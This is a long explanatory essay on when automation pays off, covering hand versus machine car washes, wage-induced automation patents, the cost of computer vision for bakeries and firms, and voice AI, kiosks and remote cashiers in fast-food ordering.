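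The decline of the machines is surprising because their owners had already paid for them. A firm deciding whether to buy the $100,000 machine in the earlier example would break even at a wage of about $18 an hour. An owner who already has the machine and can't resell it saves only the $10,000 of yearly upkeep by switching it off, so workers would be cheaper only if they did its 2,000 hours of work for less than $5 an hour. A competitor can still put the machine out of use by taking its customers, because fewer washes then have to cover the same upkeep. About 600 hand washes were operating in disused roller bays.

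Customers may have preferred hand washing for reasons other than price. The Car Wash Association put the income of hand washes in 2013–14 at about £450 million and that of the regulated sector at £159 million. The trade magazine Forecourt Trader counts 110 million hand washes and 45 million mechanical ones a year. Dividing income by washes gives an average of about £4 for a hand wash and £3.50 for a machine wash. The £4 may include extras such as interior cleaning, so a basic wash could still have been cheaper by hand. But some drivers were probably paying for a more thorough clean, or avoiding brushes that can scratch the paint.

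### Whether hand washes were cheap because they broke the law

ERPEC News Live's *Eastern Europeans clean up in the UK* reports another explanation, from petrol-station owners. Their association complained that hand washes often paid workers in cash, charged no VAT (the UK's sales tax) and kept no accounts, costing the government at least £200 million a year.

The estimate looks too high beside the industry's own figures. It amounts to 44% of the hand washes' reported income of £450 million, whereas VAT at 20% would have come to at most £90 million. Many sites may have owed no VAT, because the average income across 10,000 sites was £45,000, and in 2013 a business had to register for VAT only if its yearly sales exceeded £79,000. Either the tax loss is overstated or the hand washes were earning much more than the trade body thought.

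The evidence of underpayment is more direct but hard to quantify. Clark and Colling interviewed workers at 24 sites and describe a business model that relies on long hours and vulnerable, usually migrant, labour. Clark adds that some workers owed money to the agents who had arranged their travel or jobs. Nobody knows how common the worst abuses are, which the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *The Safe Car Wash app* attributes to a lack of data.

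Suppose a hand car wash charges £4 and four people take six minutes to clean each car, which is 24 minutes of labour. At £6.50 an hour, the legal minimum at about that time, the labour costs £2.60, leaving £1.40 for rent, water, other costs and profit. At £3 an hour, a rate that Clark and Colling cite for illegal pay in garment factories, the labour costs £1.20, leaving £2.80. On these assumptions, a wash that paid the legal minimum could survive on a cheap site, but one that paid £3 an hour would have twice as much left after wages.

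The effects of underpayment and a plentiful supply of labour are difficult to separate, because employers can more easily underpay people who have few other job options. If hand washes depended on underpayment, though, enforcing the minimum wage should bring the machines back, and they do seem to be returning. Forecourt Trader's *Focus on Car Wash & Valeting* reports a Car Wash Association estimate that the number of hand washes has fallen from possibly 20,000 before the pandemic to between 5,000 and 6,000. But that period also included lockdowns, the end of free movement from the EU and several increases in the minimum wage, so it is unclear how much underpayment had contributed to the spread of hand washes.

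### Wages and automation patents in 41 countries

In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2025) looked well beyond unusual trades like farm harvests and car washes to test whether higher pay leads firms to invent more labour-saving machines. They studied 3,236 firms that patented machinery between 1997 and 2011 and together produced just over half of the world's automation inventions in that field. To identify these inventions, they searched European patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control", found the technical categories where those terms were common, and counted patents worldwide in those categories.

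The test relies on machine makers selling abroad. Suppose two Swiss firms make packaging machines, one mainly for German factories and the other mainly for Spanish ones. A rise in German factory pay gives the first firm a stronger reason to invent machines that save labour, while both face the same conditions at home. Hémous and colleagues used each firm's patents from before the study period to estimate how much each country mattered to it, then took a weighted average of low-skill labour costs across those countries. If Germany has a weight of 60%, a 5% rise in German low-skill pay raises the firm's average by about 3%. They then compared each firm's average with its patents two years later.

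The estimated elasticity is between 2 and 5, meaning that a firm files 2% to 5% more automation patents if low-skill wages in its markets rise by 1%.

Higher pay for skilled workers reduces automation patents by a similar amount, probably because automated equipment needs skilled people to run it. A 1% rise in everyone's pay would therefore have little effect. The incentive to invent automation comes from low-skill workers becoming more expensive relative to skilled ones. The same firms' patents for other machinery did not change with wages, so strong demand for machines in general is a less likely explanation.

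Germany's Hartz labour-market reforms of 2003 to 2005 provide a test in the other direction. Economists credit them with raising employment and lowering labour costs, especially for low-skill jobs. After the reforms, foreign machine makers that depended more on the German market produced fewer automation inventions than those that depended on it less. Excluding German firms helps because the reforms could have affected German inventors in other ways.

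A 5% increase in patents doesn't mean 5% more machines in use, and the study covers machinery up to 2011, not software or AI agents. But invention can make the effect of a wage rise last. If higher wages lead to the invention of a harvester that is cheaper or needs fewer sorters, the break-even wage stays lower for later buyers even if pay falls again.

### How displaced workers can delay machines elsewhere

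Automation in one trade can make it less worthwhile in another. Workers who lose their jobs to machines look for work elsewhere, and the extra applicants can push down pay there. Suppose a laundry pays $20 an hour and is considering the $100,000 machine, which breaks even at a wage of $18. If people leaving automated warehouses bring the laundry's labour cost down to $17, the machine is no longer worth buying and the laundry keeps its staff.

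San applies this reasoning to AI. If an early advance displaced workers, labour would become more plentiful or cheaper, which would weaken the incentive to develop more labour-saving AI. That would limit both how fast the technology grows and how much unemployment it causes.

The Hartz result supports the second half of this chain, that cheaper labour leads to less automation. So does a study by Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, cited by Hémous and colleagues, which found that when a German settlement policy sent more immigrants to an area, inventors there produced less automation technology. The British car washes fit the same pattern. But the additional workers in these cases were mostly immigrants or people whom the reforms had moved into work, not people displaced by machines. None of these studies follows workers from a trade that automated into one that then delayed automating.

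A small drop in pay might be enough to delay automation. On American farms, the loss of workers led to more machines with no measurable rise in wages, and the same model works in reverse. If many firms are close to their break-even wage, paying slightly less is enough for them to hire people instead of buying machines. A minimum wage would limit the drop, at least among employers who obey it, and displaced workers might then stay unemployed or take illegally paid jobs like those at some car washes.

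The effect also depends on whose pay falls. Hémous and colleagues estimate that lower pay for skilled workers goes with more automation patents. If AI displaced mainly well-paid professionals and that relationship still held, their falling pay would encourage the automation of low-skill work.

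## Computer vision in a small bakery and across the US economy

Bakers look over their ingredients to make sure nothing has spoiled. Computer vision, which is software that recognises things in images, could in principle do this with a camera, but the system costs so much to build that even a large rise in pay would not justify it for a small bakery. On farms and at car washes, by contrast, a change in the supply of labour could decide whether a machine was worth using. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), by Svanberg, Li and colleagues, uses the bakery example to introduce a study of visual work across US businesses. Most of the team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a joint laboratory of MIT and IBM funded the research.

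### Why the bakery keeps its bakers

The bakery has five bakers who cost $48,000 a year each. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of their work, or about 29 minutes of each baker's eight-hour day. A system that took over the whole task would save 6% of the bakers' combined cost of $240,000, or $14,400 a year. At 2,000 working hours per baker, that is 600 hours of work at $24 an hour.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Spread over five years at their interest rate of 5%, these costs come to about $650,000 a year, or 45 times the saving. The system would break even only if the bakers earned about $1,080 an hour, so doubling their pay would not make it worthwhile. Computing adds little to the total, since running the system for 600 hours would cost about $240 at the study's prices.

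The development cost comes from a single IBM project, which forecast demand and did not involve images. More than 80% of it paid for six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, so Svanberg and colleagues also priced a "bare-bones" version, in which images and computing are free and two less expensive engineers adapt an existing model. This version costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain, which lowers the break-even wage to about $270 an hour. Each of these engineers still costs $16,666 a month, which is more than the bakery would save in a year.

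The estimated saving may be too high. The 6% comes from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and reflects how important the task is to the job, not how long it takes. Bakers also see the flour anyway while weighing it. Svanberg and colleagues left out other tasks for this reason, such as spotting contraband while searching a prison cell, and a strict reading of their rule might exclude the baker's check too. Any time saved would come in scattered minutes, which would be hard to cut from the bakery's payroll.

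If pay and duties stayed the same, a bakery would need about 226 bakers for the full system to pay for itself, or about 56 for the bare-bones version. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the minimum viable scale.

### The cost of accuracy

To extend the calculation to the whole economy, the team searched almost 20,000 task descriptions in O\*NET and found 420 tasks that computer vision might be able to do. Economists call such tasks "exposed" to the technology. For each one, the team estimated the accuracy required, the cost of a system that accurate, and the pay of the people who do the task now.

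The accuracy requirements came from an online survey of people familiar with each job. Respondents gave the highest error rate a worker could have and still be considered qualified. An average of nine people answered for each task, and the average required accuracy was about 92%.

The team assumed that a firm would start from a general image model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on labelled examples of the firm's own task. In their cost formula, the number of images needed rises very steeply as the permitted error rate falls:

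images needed ∝ (error rate)^(−1/0.12)

Halving the error rate therefore takes about 320 times as many images. If 1,000 images were enough for 90% accuracy, 95% would take about 320,000. At $1 per labelled image, the cost would rise from $1,000 to about $320,000. The formula is least certain for the roughly 40% of the tasks that require more than 95% accuracy, because its underlying data stop at that level.

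Finally, the team compared the cost of each system over five years with the full labour cost of everyone in a firm who does the task. Visual tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Firms would save money by automating tasks that make up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay.

The 23% is an early result that combines 2022 wages with engineering costs from a project several years older. It is not very sensitive to any one cost assumption, since lowering a single cost raised it to 33% at most. The bare-bones version raised it to 49%. Company size matters more, since a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

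Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* identifies the expense of adapting a general system to each workplace, the "last mile", as the obstacle to automation. The team also finds that costs have to fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. If the cost of a system fell by 10% a year, less than half of exposed pay would be worth automating even in 2042.

### Automating part of a task

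The 2024 study allowed a firm only two choices, a system as good as its workers or no system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026), by an overlapping team, added partial automation. It covers the same 420 tasks, in 263 occupations, and draws on a 2023 survey of 3,778 people whom the authors call domain experts. These were members of an online panel who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the job.

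To measure the cost of accuracy, the team fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations, varying the number of images, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to distinguish. They also tracked its progress during training. Adding images, enlarging the model and training for longer each improved the results by smaller and smaller amounts.

The team then needed to know how much work an imperfect system saves. They measured a task's complexity by its entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty a worker has to remove to reach an answer. Sorting an item into one of eight equally likely categories takes three yes-or-no questions, since each question halves the options. If a system narrows the options to two, one question is left for the worker. The share of the work that the system replaces is

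r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

Here H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the system runs, and H_required is what remains after a person does the job to the usual standard. If the usual standard is perfection, r is (3 − 1) / (3 − 0), or two thirds. If workers' normal mistakes leave half a question's worth of uncertainty, r is 2 / 2.5, or 80%, because the workers themselves remove less uncertainty.

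Li and colleagues used the formula to compare two systems. The larger one had four times as many training images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times the size.

| Categories to tell apart | Work replaced by the smaller system | Work replaced by the larger system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

Ten categories give slightly higher shares than two because people take longer to choose, so there is more work to save. With more than ten, the loss of accuracy outweighs the extra work saved. For a simple task, the larger system adds only about ten percentage points, which may not be worth the extra cost.

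Suppose a firm pays workers $1 million a year to do a visual task. A system that does 80% of the work costs $400,000 a year, one that does 95% costs $500,000, and one that does all of it costs $900,000. Including pay for the remaining work, the totals are $600,000, $550,000 and $900,000. Full automation is cheaper than using only workers, but automating 95% is cheaper still, because automating the last 5% would cost another $400,000 and save only $50,000 in pay.

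The number of categories also helps explain why some jobs are easier to automate. Identifying and counting species takes up 13.2% of the work of zoologists and wildlife biologists and involves more than 250 categories. Even if one system served a whole industry, employers could profitably automate only 5.9% of their work. Airport security screeners choose among 15 categories at most, and employers could profitably automate almost all of their visual work, which is about 24% of the job.

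The entropy measure probably makes partial automation look better than it is. It assumes that the time a worker needs is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments on reaction and reading times. A radiologist who receives a shortlist of two diagnoses still has to examine the scan, and may take nearly as long as before. In Lijo's model of review, checking time also fell much more slowly than the error rate.

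### Why the two estimates differ

Li and colleagues find that if each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of exposed pay. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

The estimate fell from 23% to about 11%, although giving firms the option of partial automation should, by itself, have raised it. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they changed several other assumptions, and most of those changes make automation less attractive. The lower estimate does not mean that computer vision became a worse investment between the two studies.

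| Assumption | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Work the system can replace | The whole task | Only the visual part of the task |
| Accuracy required | The worst that an employer would accept | What workers typically achieve |
| Systems needed | One per task | One for each check within a task |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Labelling | Price per image estimated from a survey | Eight people label each image |
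| Jobs within a firm | About ten occupations per workplace | The same mix as the firm's industry |

Counting only the visual part of a task reduces the saving but not the engineering cost. Inflation also raised that cost, to $2.14 million plus $295,000 a year. The assumption about job mix probably spreads a firm's staff across more occupations, so each one has fewer workers to justify the cost of a system.

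Dividing a task into separate checks raises costs in two ways. A light-truck driver's vehicle inspection can involve 20 checks, such as whether there is enough oil. Each check needs its own training images and has to be far more accurate than the inspection as a whole. To match a driver who gets 10% of inspections wrong, each of the 20 systems can have an error rate of only about 0.5%.

Neither study shows how much each change contributed. More frequent retraining is unlikely to explain much, because Svanberg and colleagues found that retraining every two months had little effect on their result. Required accuracy and the price of images had more effect in their tests, so the stricter standard and the additional labelling are more likely causes.

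### Sharing one system among many firms

A bakery that can't afford a system could share one with other bakeries. The full version would cost about $650,000 a year and break even if 46 bakeries of the same size used it. The bare-bones version would need 12. If 1,000 bakeries shared the full version, the engineering would cost each of them about $650 a year, against a saving of $14,400.

The national estimates also depend on how widely each system is shared. If a single system did each task for the whole country, Svanberg and colleagues find that automation would be worthwhile for 88% of exposed pay. Li and colleagues put the figure at 99.6%, or 96.7% if each industry group had its own system. Exposed work is such a small part of the economy that even the highest figure amounts to less than 4% of all US pay.

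These results weaken one of Li and colleagues' main conclusions, that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement rather than just a stage on the way to full automation. In their national scenario, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. When thousands of firms share the cost of a system, the last few points of accuracy are worth paying for. Partial automation is the main outcome only if each firm pays for its own system.

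Svanberg and colleagues doubt that sharing will spread quickly. A system trained in one workplace may fail in another, firms may refuse to hand over their images, and finding customers costs money. A supplier with no competitors could also keep most of the benefit. If it charged a bakery $14,000 a year, the bakery would gain only $400, however little the system cost to run. The Brookings article points out that the 88% figure assumes competitive prices.

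Japanese bakeries already share a vision system, though for a different task. Fresh bread often has no wrapper to carry a barcode, so cashiers have to recognise each item and remember its price. BakeryScan, made by the Japanese company Brain, identifies everything on a customer's tray within a second and displays the prices, according to S&T Office Tokyo's *AI bakeries know what you are buying for instant check-out*. Large shops may sell 100 kinds of bread, but the system lets new part-timers serve customers quickly.

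A branch of the Andersen bakery chain said BakeryScan had halved the time it took to process a purchase, according to Business Reporter's article *the cash register that can tell a croissant from a donut*. Staff still work at the till, so this is partial automation. Brain's chief executive said many bakery managers were struggling to recruit. For a shop with unfilled jobs, faster service may be worth paying for even if it doesn't reduce anyone's hours.

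### General models that need little training

Both MIT studies start from a general image model and count the cost of adapting it. Some newer models may need no adaptation, because a user can describe in words what to look for. The user then pays a fraction of a cent per image. The developer has already paid for the training, and all its customers share that cost.

*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared this approach with a custom-trained detector on 5,000 everyday photographs. The custom detector was 91.2% accurate, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 was 68.5% accurate and OpenAI's GPT-4 71.3%. A custom system for 100 kinds of object cost $11,616 upfront, including $10,800 to label the training images. It then cost about $0.00004 an image to run, against $0.00025 for Gemini, so it becomes cheaper than Gemini only after about 55 million images. A system for ten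 kinds of object costs $1,634 upfront and becomes cheaper after 7.8 million images.

This calculation leaves out the cost of correcting Gemini's additional mistakes. If a worker paid $24 an hour takes 15 seconds to correct a mistake, each correction costs 10 cents. Assuming one object per image, Gemini makes about 23 more mistakes per 100 images than the custom detector, which adds more than two cents to the cost of each image. The custom system then becomes cheaper after about half a million images instead of 55 million. The models in this test are now old, and a more accurate general model would raise that break-even point.

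General models have an advantage when the objects change often, since a custom detector recognises only what its training covered. On 50 kinds of product that the custom detector had never seen, Gemini scored 52.3% and the detector scored zero. But the general models were 75% to 85% accurate on popular electronics and only 25% to 40% accurate on rare equipment. Svanberg and colleagues had expected this weakness in one of their case studies, where a manufacturer wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photographs. They doubted that any general model would have seen enough of those parts to tell them apart.

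Research on medical images suggests that adapting a model need not be expensive. For *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues trained a range of models to recognise eye disease. Small models first trained on ordinary photographs were good enough for most tasks and reached 98% to 99% accuracy on two of them. A much larger model first trained on retinal images was worth its cost only for the hardest task, grading the severity of diabetic eye disease. All the models still needed labelled examples of each task.

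Custom models can also remain the better choice when training data is plentiful. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a small model trained from scratch on images of cells matched or beat large general models and ran more than ten times faster than the largest. But the extra speed would save little money. One large model took about 25 milliseconds per image, so a million images would take about seven hours and cost less than $3 at the $0.34 an hour that Svanberg and colleagues assume for a cloud processor.

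For the bakery, the choice of model therefore matters less than the cost of installing and maintaining the system. Al-Hamadani budgets only $300 for engineering in a 100-category system, while the bare-bones version in the MIT study includes $165,000. If $11,616 covered everything, the system would cost the bakery about $2,700 a year and save it up to $14,400 a year. Even with no upkeep, the bakery could afford at most about $62,000 upfront. Renting a model avoids the labelling and training, but someone still has to mount the cameras, fit them into the bakery's routine and deal with false alarms.

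Li and colleagues argue that their reasoning also applies to language models, because they also become more expensive to improve as they get better. The argument works for partial automation, since a firm may still find it cheaper to have people handle the hardest cases. Their 11% figure does not apply to language models, because it assumes that each firm spends more than $2 million on engineering for every task it automates. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that language models transfer between workplaces more easily than vision models, and that firms often already have the text needed to adapt them. They leave open how many language tasks need no adaptation.

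## Taking fast-food orders with kiosks and voice AI

The branches of a fast-food chain sell nearly the same menu, so a supplier can spread the cost of one ordering system over thousands of them, which is harder to do with a camera that checks ingredients in small bakeries. Some chains use kiosks, touchscreens where customers enter their own orders, and others use voice AI to take drivers' spoken orders at the drive-through. A few restaurants pay people in lower-wage countries to take orders remotely. Each method replaces only part of a cashier's job, so the restaurant may save fewer paid hours than it expects.

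### What an order-taker does in a shift

A drive-through order taker often also takes payments, hands over food and helps in the kitchen when the lane is quiet, while voice AI only takes orders. Hi Auto, a voice AI supplier, processes more than 100 million orders a year at roughly 1,000 restaurants, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. That is about 100,000 orders per restaurant a year, or 274 a day.

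Suppose a restaurant with that many orders is open 16 hours a day, and each order takes a minute for listening, half a minute for payment and half a minute for handing over the food. The rush of 40 orders an hour in the table is also an assumption.

| Minutes of work | Average hour (17 orders) | Rush hour (40 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | 17 | 40 |
| Taking payment | 8.5 | 20 |
| Handing over food | 8.5 | 20 |
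| Total | 34 | 80 |
| Total with voice AI | 17 | 40 |

In an average hour, one person can do all this work even without voice AI. The system frees 17 minutes for cooking or cleaning, but the restaurant still needs someone at the window. In the rush hour, voice AI reduces the work from more than one person can handle to less than that, so the manager can drop a position. Listening to orders takes about 4.6 hours a day, but the restaurant is likely to save wages only for the part that falls in busy periods. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) notes that some drive-throughs have a single stop for ordering, payment and pickup. These may have no separate order-taker to remove.

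A promotional article in Restaurant Dive (2026) reports a saving of three to eight labour hours a day at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, a US chain that tested Hi Auto's system in 30 restaurants. The lower half of that range fits the calculation above. Eight hours would require a much busier restaurant or longer orders. According to the article, staff could spend more time on food and customers, so the restaurants probably still paid for some of the saved hours.

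### Kiosks and self-service petrol

With a kiosk, the customer does the order-taker's work for free. Drivers began doing the same at petrol stations decades earlier, when they started filling their own tanks. In the US, the share of stations with self-service pumps rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1997. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) used census records of individual stations from 1977 to 1992 to measure how much labour self-service saved.

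They modelled a station's workforce as a fixed number of staff plus the attendants needed at the pumps:

staff = fixed staff + α_full × full-service refuelling + α_self × self-service refuelling

Refuelling is the total time cars spend at the pumps in a year, estimated from gallons sold, divided by the hours one attendant works in a year. Each α is the number of attendants needed for each car at a pump. The preferred estimates are about 1.58 for full service and 1.22 for self-service, so self-service needed roughly three quarters of the labour. For a station selling 700,000 gallons a year, refuelling is about 2.5, so the station would need four attendants with full service and three with self-service. In other versions of the estimate, the reduction in labour ranges from a sixth to a half.

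The saving was small partly because a worker still had to take payment, since card readers at the pump were rare until after the study period. Kiosks usually take payment as well as orders, so they could save a larger share of the order-taker's time, but someone still has to hand over the food.

Drivers also received a discount for pumping their own gas. Converting a typical pump to self-service saved about $1,680 a year in wages (in 1992 dollars), but the lower price reduced the station's revenue by $5,740 to $10,740. Basker and colleagues think full-service stations charged willing drivers a premium well above the cost of serving them. Self-service stations also sold about 50% more per pump, which may have made up some of the difference. A restaurant that charges the same at the kiosk as at the counter doesn't lose revenue to a discount.

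Basker and colleagues found that gas stations in states with higher minimum wages had a larger share of self-service pumps, even after controlling for station size, ownership and local competition. This is a correlation, and California's $20 fast-food wage offers a more direct test of whether higher pay leads restaurants to install kiosks.

Phone apps also shift the work of entering orders to customers. For Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), mystery shoppers posing as ordinary customers ordered by app and collected their food inside a restaurant. They spent 3 minutes 29 seconds there, compared with about 7 minutes for people who ordered at a counter, partly because the kitchen could start cooking before they arrived. But only 88% of the app orders were correct, compared with 95% at the counter. An order typed by the customer can't be misheard, so at least some of the mistakes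 probably came from the kitchen, and a better order-taker, human or machine, could not prevent those.

### Voice AI moves in and out of restaurants

A voice system converts the driver's speech to text. A language model or similar software matches the text to items on the menu, including changes such as "no onions", and a synthetic voice confirms the order. The system then sends the order to the till and the kitchen screen. If the system gets stuck, a worker in the restaurant takes over through a headset.

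McDonald's tested a voice-ordering system from IBM in more than 100 restaurants and ended the partnership in 2024, after customers posted videos of botched orders. McDonald's told Fortune (2024) that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its restaurants' future. By October 2026 it was testing another system, Archy, which takes orders in English and Spanish. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that McDonald's puts Archy's accuracy at over 90%. At that rate, Archy gets up to one order in ten wrong, about the same as human order-takers.

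Taco Bell used voice AI in about 100 restaurants in 2024 and more than 500 by 2025. That year, customer complaints spread online and the chain began to reconsider the technology. One prankster had ordered 18,000 cups of water. But Taco Bell kept expanding its use of voice AI, and FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus* reports that the technology was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states by 30 June 2026.

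Mike MacLennan, who runs the voice AI start-up Arc, blames the earlier failures on suppliers that tried to cut labour with models that were only "80% good". *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here* (Lazarus, 2026) reports his claim that Arc's system gets more than 95% of orders right without help. Arc checks whether the AI finished the order alone and whether the food matched what the customer asked for.

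### How often staff step in

Intouch Insight checked this in January 2025 by sending mystery shoppers on 40 visits to each of three chains. Staff stepped in on 26 of the 120 visits, or 22%. The rate was 3% at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, according to The Next Web. The Bojangles figure reflects a single visit, so the true rate there could be 10%.

Bojangles, the chain with the fewest interventions, also had the least accurate orders, with 78% correct compared with 80% at Wendy's and 93% at Taco Bell. Intouch Insight's benchmark for human order-takers was 89%. Bojangles' system may have been better at completing orders without intervention but no better at interpreting them.

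Every shopper had to ask for a change to a menu item, and the AI's failure to handle these changes caused 65% of the wrong orders. Drivers who order standard meals are easier to serve, so intervention rates may be lower in daily use.

In a second round of 120 visits in mid-2025, orders were 95% accurate when an employee stepped in and 81% accurate when the AI handled everything. A restaurant that discouraged staff from intervening would save more labour but might get more orders wrong.

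Accuracy has since improved. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), which covered Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, 90.8% of orders at AI locations were correct, up from 82.5% a year earlier. That is ten more correct orders out of 120, so chance could explain part of the improvement. Although the restaurants were supposed to be using the AI, it took part in only 92 of the 120 orders and completed 77 alone. Restaurants that pay a flat fee save nothing during the hours when the system is off.

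### The break-even wage of a voice system

Few suppliers publish prices, but we can estimate one from the accounts of Presto, a restaurant technology company. Presto (2023) projected yearly revenue of $17.6 million from voice AI in 1,270 restaurants, or about $13,900 per restaurant ($1,155 a month). This is only a rough guide to what restaurants pay now, because the projection is three years old and partly reflects contracts that Presto had not yet signed.

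The break-even wage also needs these assumptions:

- **Volume:** 100,000 orders a year, the average for Hi Auto's restaurants.
- **Human time:** one minute of listening per order, or 1,667 hours a year.
- **Review time:** an employee who steps in spends a full minute on the order, as if the AI had done nothing.
- **Installation:** no separate charge. Some suppliers now provide the equipment free, as a press release carried by Eagle Country shows, though they may recover its cost through the fee.

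At Bojangles' 3% intervention rate, the system saves 1,617 hours a year, and the break-even wage is $13,900 divided by 1,617, or about $8.60 an hour. At Wendy's 33% rate, it saves 1,117 hours and breaks even at about $12.40. An average part-time worker in leisure and hospitality costs $17.21 an hour, so the system can be cheaper than a person even if staff have to help with a third of orders.

But this assumes that the restaurant stops paying for every hour of listening that the system saves. If it can cut only half of those hours, the break-even wage doubles to about $17 at 3% intervention, where the system would cost about the same as a part-time worker, and to about $25 at 33%, where it would cost considerably more. The break-even wages would also double for a restaurant with half as many orders, even if it could cut every saved hour.

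Wrong orders can matter more than interventions. Suppose each wrong order costs the restaurant $2 in food, refunds and staff time, and that the restaurant would match the 89% accuracy benchmark without the AI. The next table adds the cost of extra mistakes to the system's price, or subtracts the savings where the AI made fewer. It uses Presto's price for all three chains, although they have other suppliers.

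| | Bojangles | Taco Bell | Wendy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in which staff stepped in | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| Correct orders | 78% | 93% | 80% |
| Break-even wage without the cost of mistakes | $8.60 | $11.90 | $12.40 |
| Break-even wage with the cost of mistakes | $22 | $5 | $29 |

Including the cost of mistakes moves the lowest break-even wage from Bojangles to Taco Bell. Each chain's accuracy figure comes from only 40 visits, so the table is better evidence that accuracy matters than that one chain made a better purchase. If voice AI is now as accurate as people, as the 2026 visits suggest, there is no cost from extra mistakes, and the lower break-even wages that exclude it apply.

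### Larger orders, speed and staff turnover

Suppliers increasingly sell voice AI as a way to raise sales, because it can suggest a drink or dessert to every customer. Lee's reported that the average order grew by about 1.5%, and Arc claims 4% to 5%. Assuming $10 an order, 100,000 orders a year bring in $1 million. If 60% of the added sales remains after ingredient costs, a 1.5% increase is worth $9,000 a year and a 4.5% increase $27,000. The smaller gain would lower the break-even wage at a 3% intervention rate from $8.60 to about $3. The larger gain would cover the whole fee even if the system saved no labor.

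The mystery shoppers' results fit the smaller figure better. In 2026, shoppers heard a suggestion on 79% of visits to AI locations, about 20 percentage points more than at other branches of the same chains. Presto's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023) reports that nearly 35% of customers accept a suggestion. So for every 100 orders, 20 more customers would hear a suggestion and seven of them would buy something. If those seven each spent $2 more, sales would rise by 1.4%. Acceptance was much lower, at 5% to 6%, when one of Arc's customers tried offering a milkshake at the end of each order.

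The evidence that voice AI makes drive-throughs faster is weaker. Fortune (2024) reported that service at Wendy's first AI drive-through was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. In January 2025, Intouch Insight found that visits to AI locations took 12 seconds less than its benchmark. However, the benchmark covered ten chains, and some were slower than others to begin with. Taco Bell's AI visits averaged 5 minutes 15 seconds, faster than the benchmark but a minute slower than Taco Bell's own average in 2024. The lanes were busier in the AI test, so the technology may not have caused the delay. When Intouch Insight compared AI locations with other branches of the same three chains in 2026, visit times differed by one second.

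Voice AI may also make the job less tiring, since workers no longer have to listen to one customer while serving another. Restaurant Dive lists a 17% fall in staff turnover among the benefits at Lee's, and Taco Bell told Fox Business (*Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*) that workers stay longer at its locations with voice AI. If a restaurant hires 25 people a year and spends $1,500 on recruiting and training each one, 17% fewer departures would save it about $6,400, nearly half the system's fee. Both claims come from companies with an interest in the technology, and early adopters may be better managed anyway.

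A chain may also have to spend money before it can use the system. Lee's first had to put its restaurants on one till system and one menu database.

### Order-takers in other countries

Presto's system relied heavily on people outside the restaurant, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). The first version of Presto's own technology turned speech into text, and workers in countries such as the Philippines and India then entered every order by hand. A later version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed these workers for about 70% of orders. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

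Presto had told investors that its system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff, not by remote workers. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto later said the remote workers kept orders accurate while the system learned from their corrections. According to its website, Presto now openly sells an "agent-led" version in which remote workers take the orders, alongside versions that use more AI.

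Mystery shoppers would have made the same mistake, because they can tell when a restaurant employee takes over but not when someone abroad corrects an order. Hi Auto (2024) listed "human oversight" as part of its system a year before the Bojangles visits. It gave no details, but the 3% intervention rate may exclude orders that remote workers corrected. Remote work would not change the restaurant's break-even wage, since the fee covers it, but it would affect whether the supplier can make money at that price and whether the saving comes from AI or cheap labour.

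Some restaurants use remote workers without any AI. Happy Cashier, a New York company, connects cashiers in the Philippines to screens in restaurants by video. According to Food On Demand, the cashiers often earn about $3 an hour, and around 100 New York restaurants were using them in 2024. The city's minimum wage was $16 that year. At Sansan Chicken, they greet customers, explain the menu, help people use the kiosk and take delivery orders by phone, Fortune (2024) reported. They can also resolve disputes with delivery services, so they do more of a cashier's job than a voice system does, although they cannot hand over food.

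At Presto's price and a 3% intervention rate, voice AI breaks even at a wage of about $8.60 an hour, which is well below New York's minimum but almost three times what these remote cashiers earn. The cashiers may still cost more than voice AI because they are also paid while they wait for customers. Keeping one on duty 16 hours a day at $3 an hour would cost about $17,500 a year, more than Presto's fee, and less than a third of that time would be spent taking orders.

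If two restaurants shared one worker, each would pay about $8,800 and voice AI would be the more expensive choice, though customers might have to wait when both were busy. A larger pool of workers serving many restaurants would reduce these waits. These figures count only wages, and Happy Cashier's prices must also cover training, supervision and profit. Even so, a system that is cheaper than an American cashier may cost more than a remote one.

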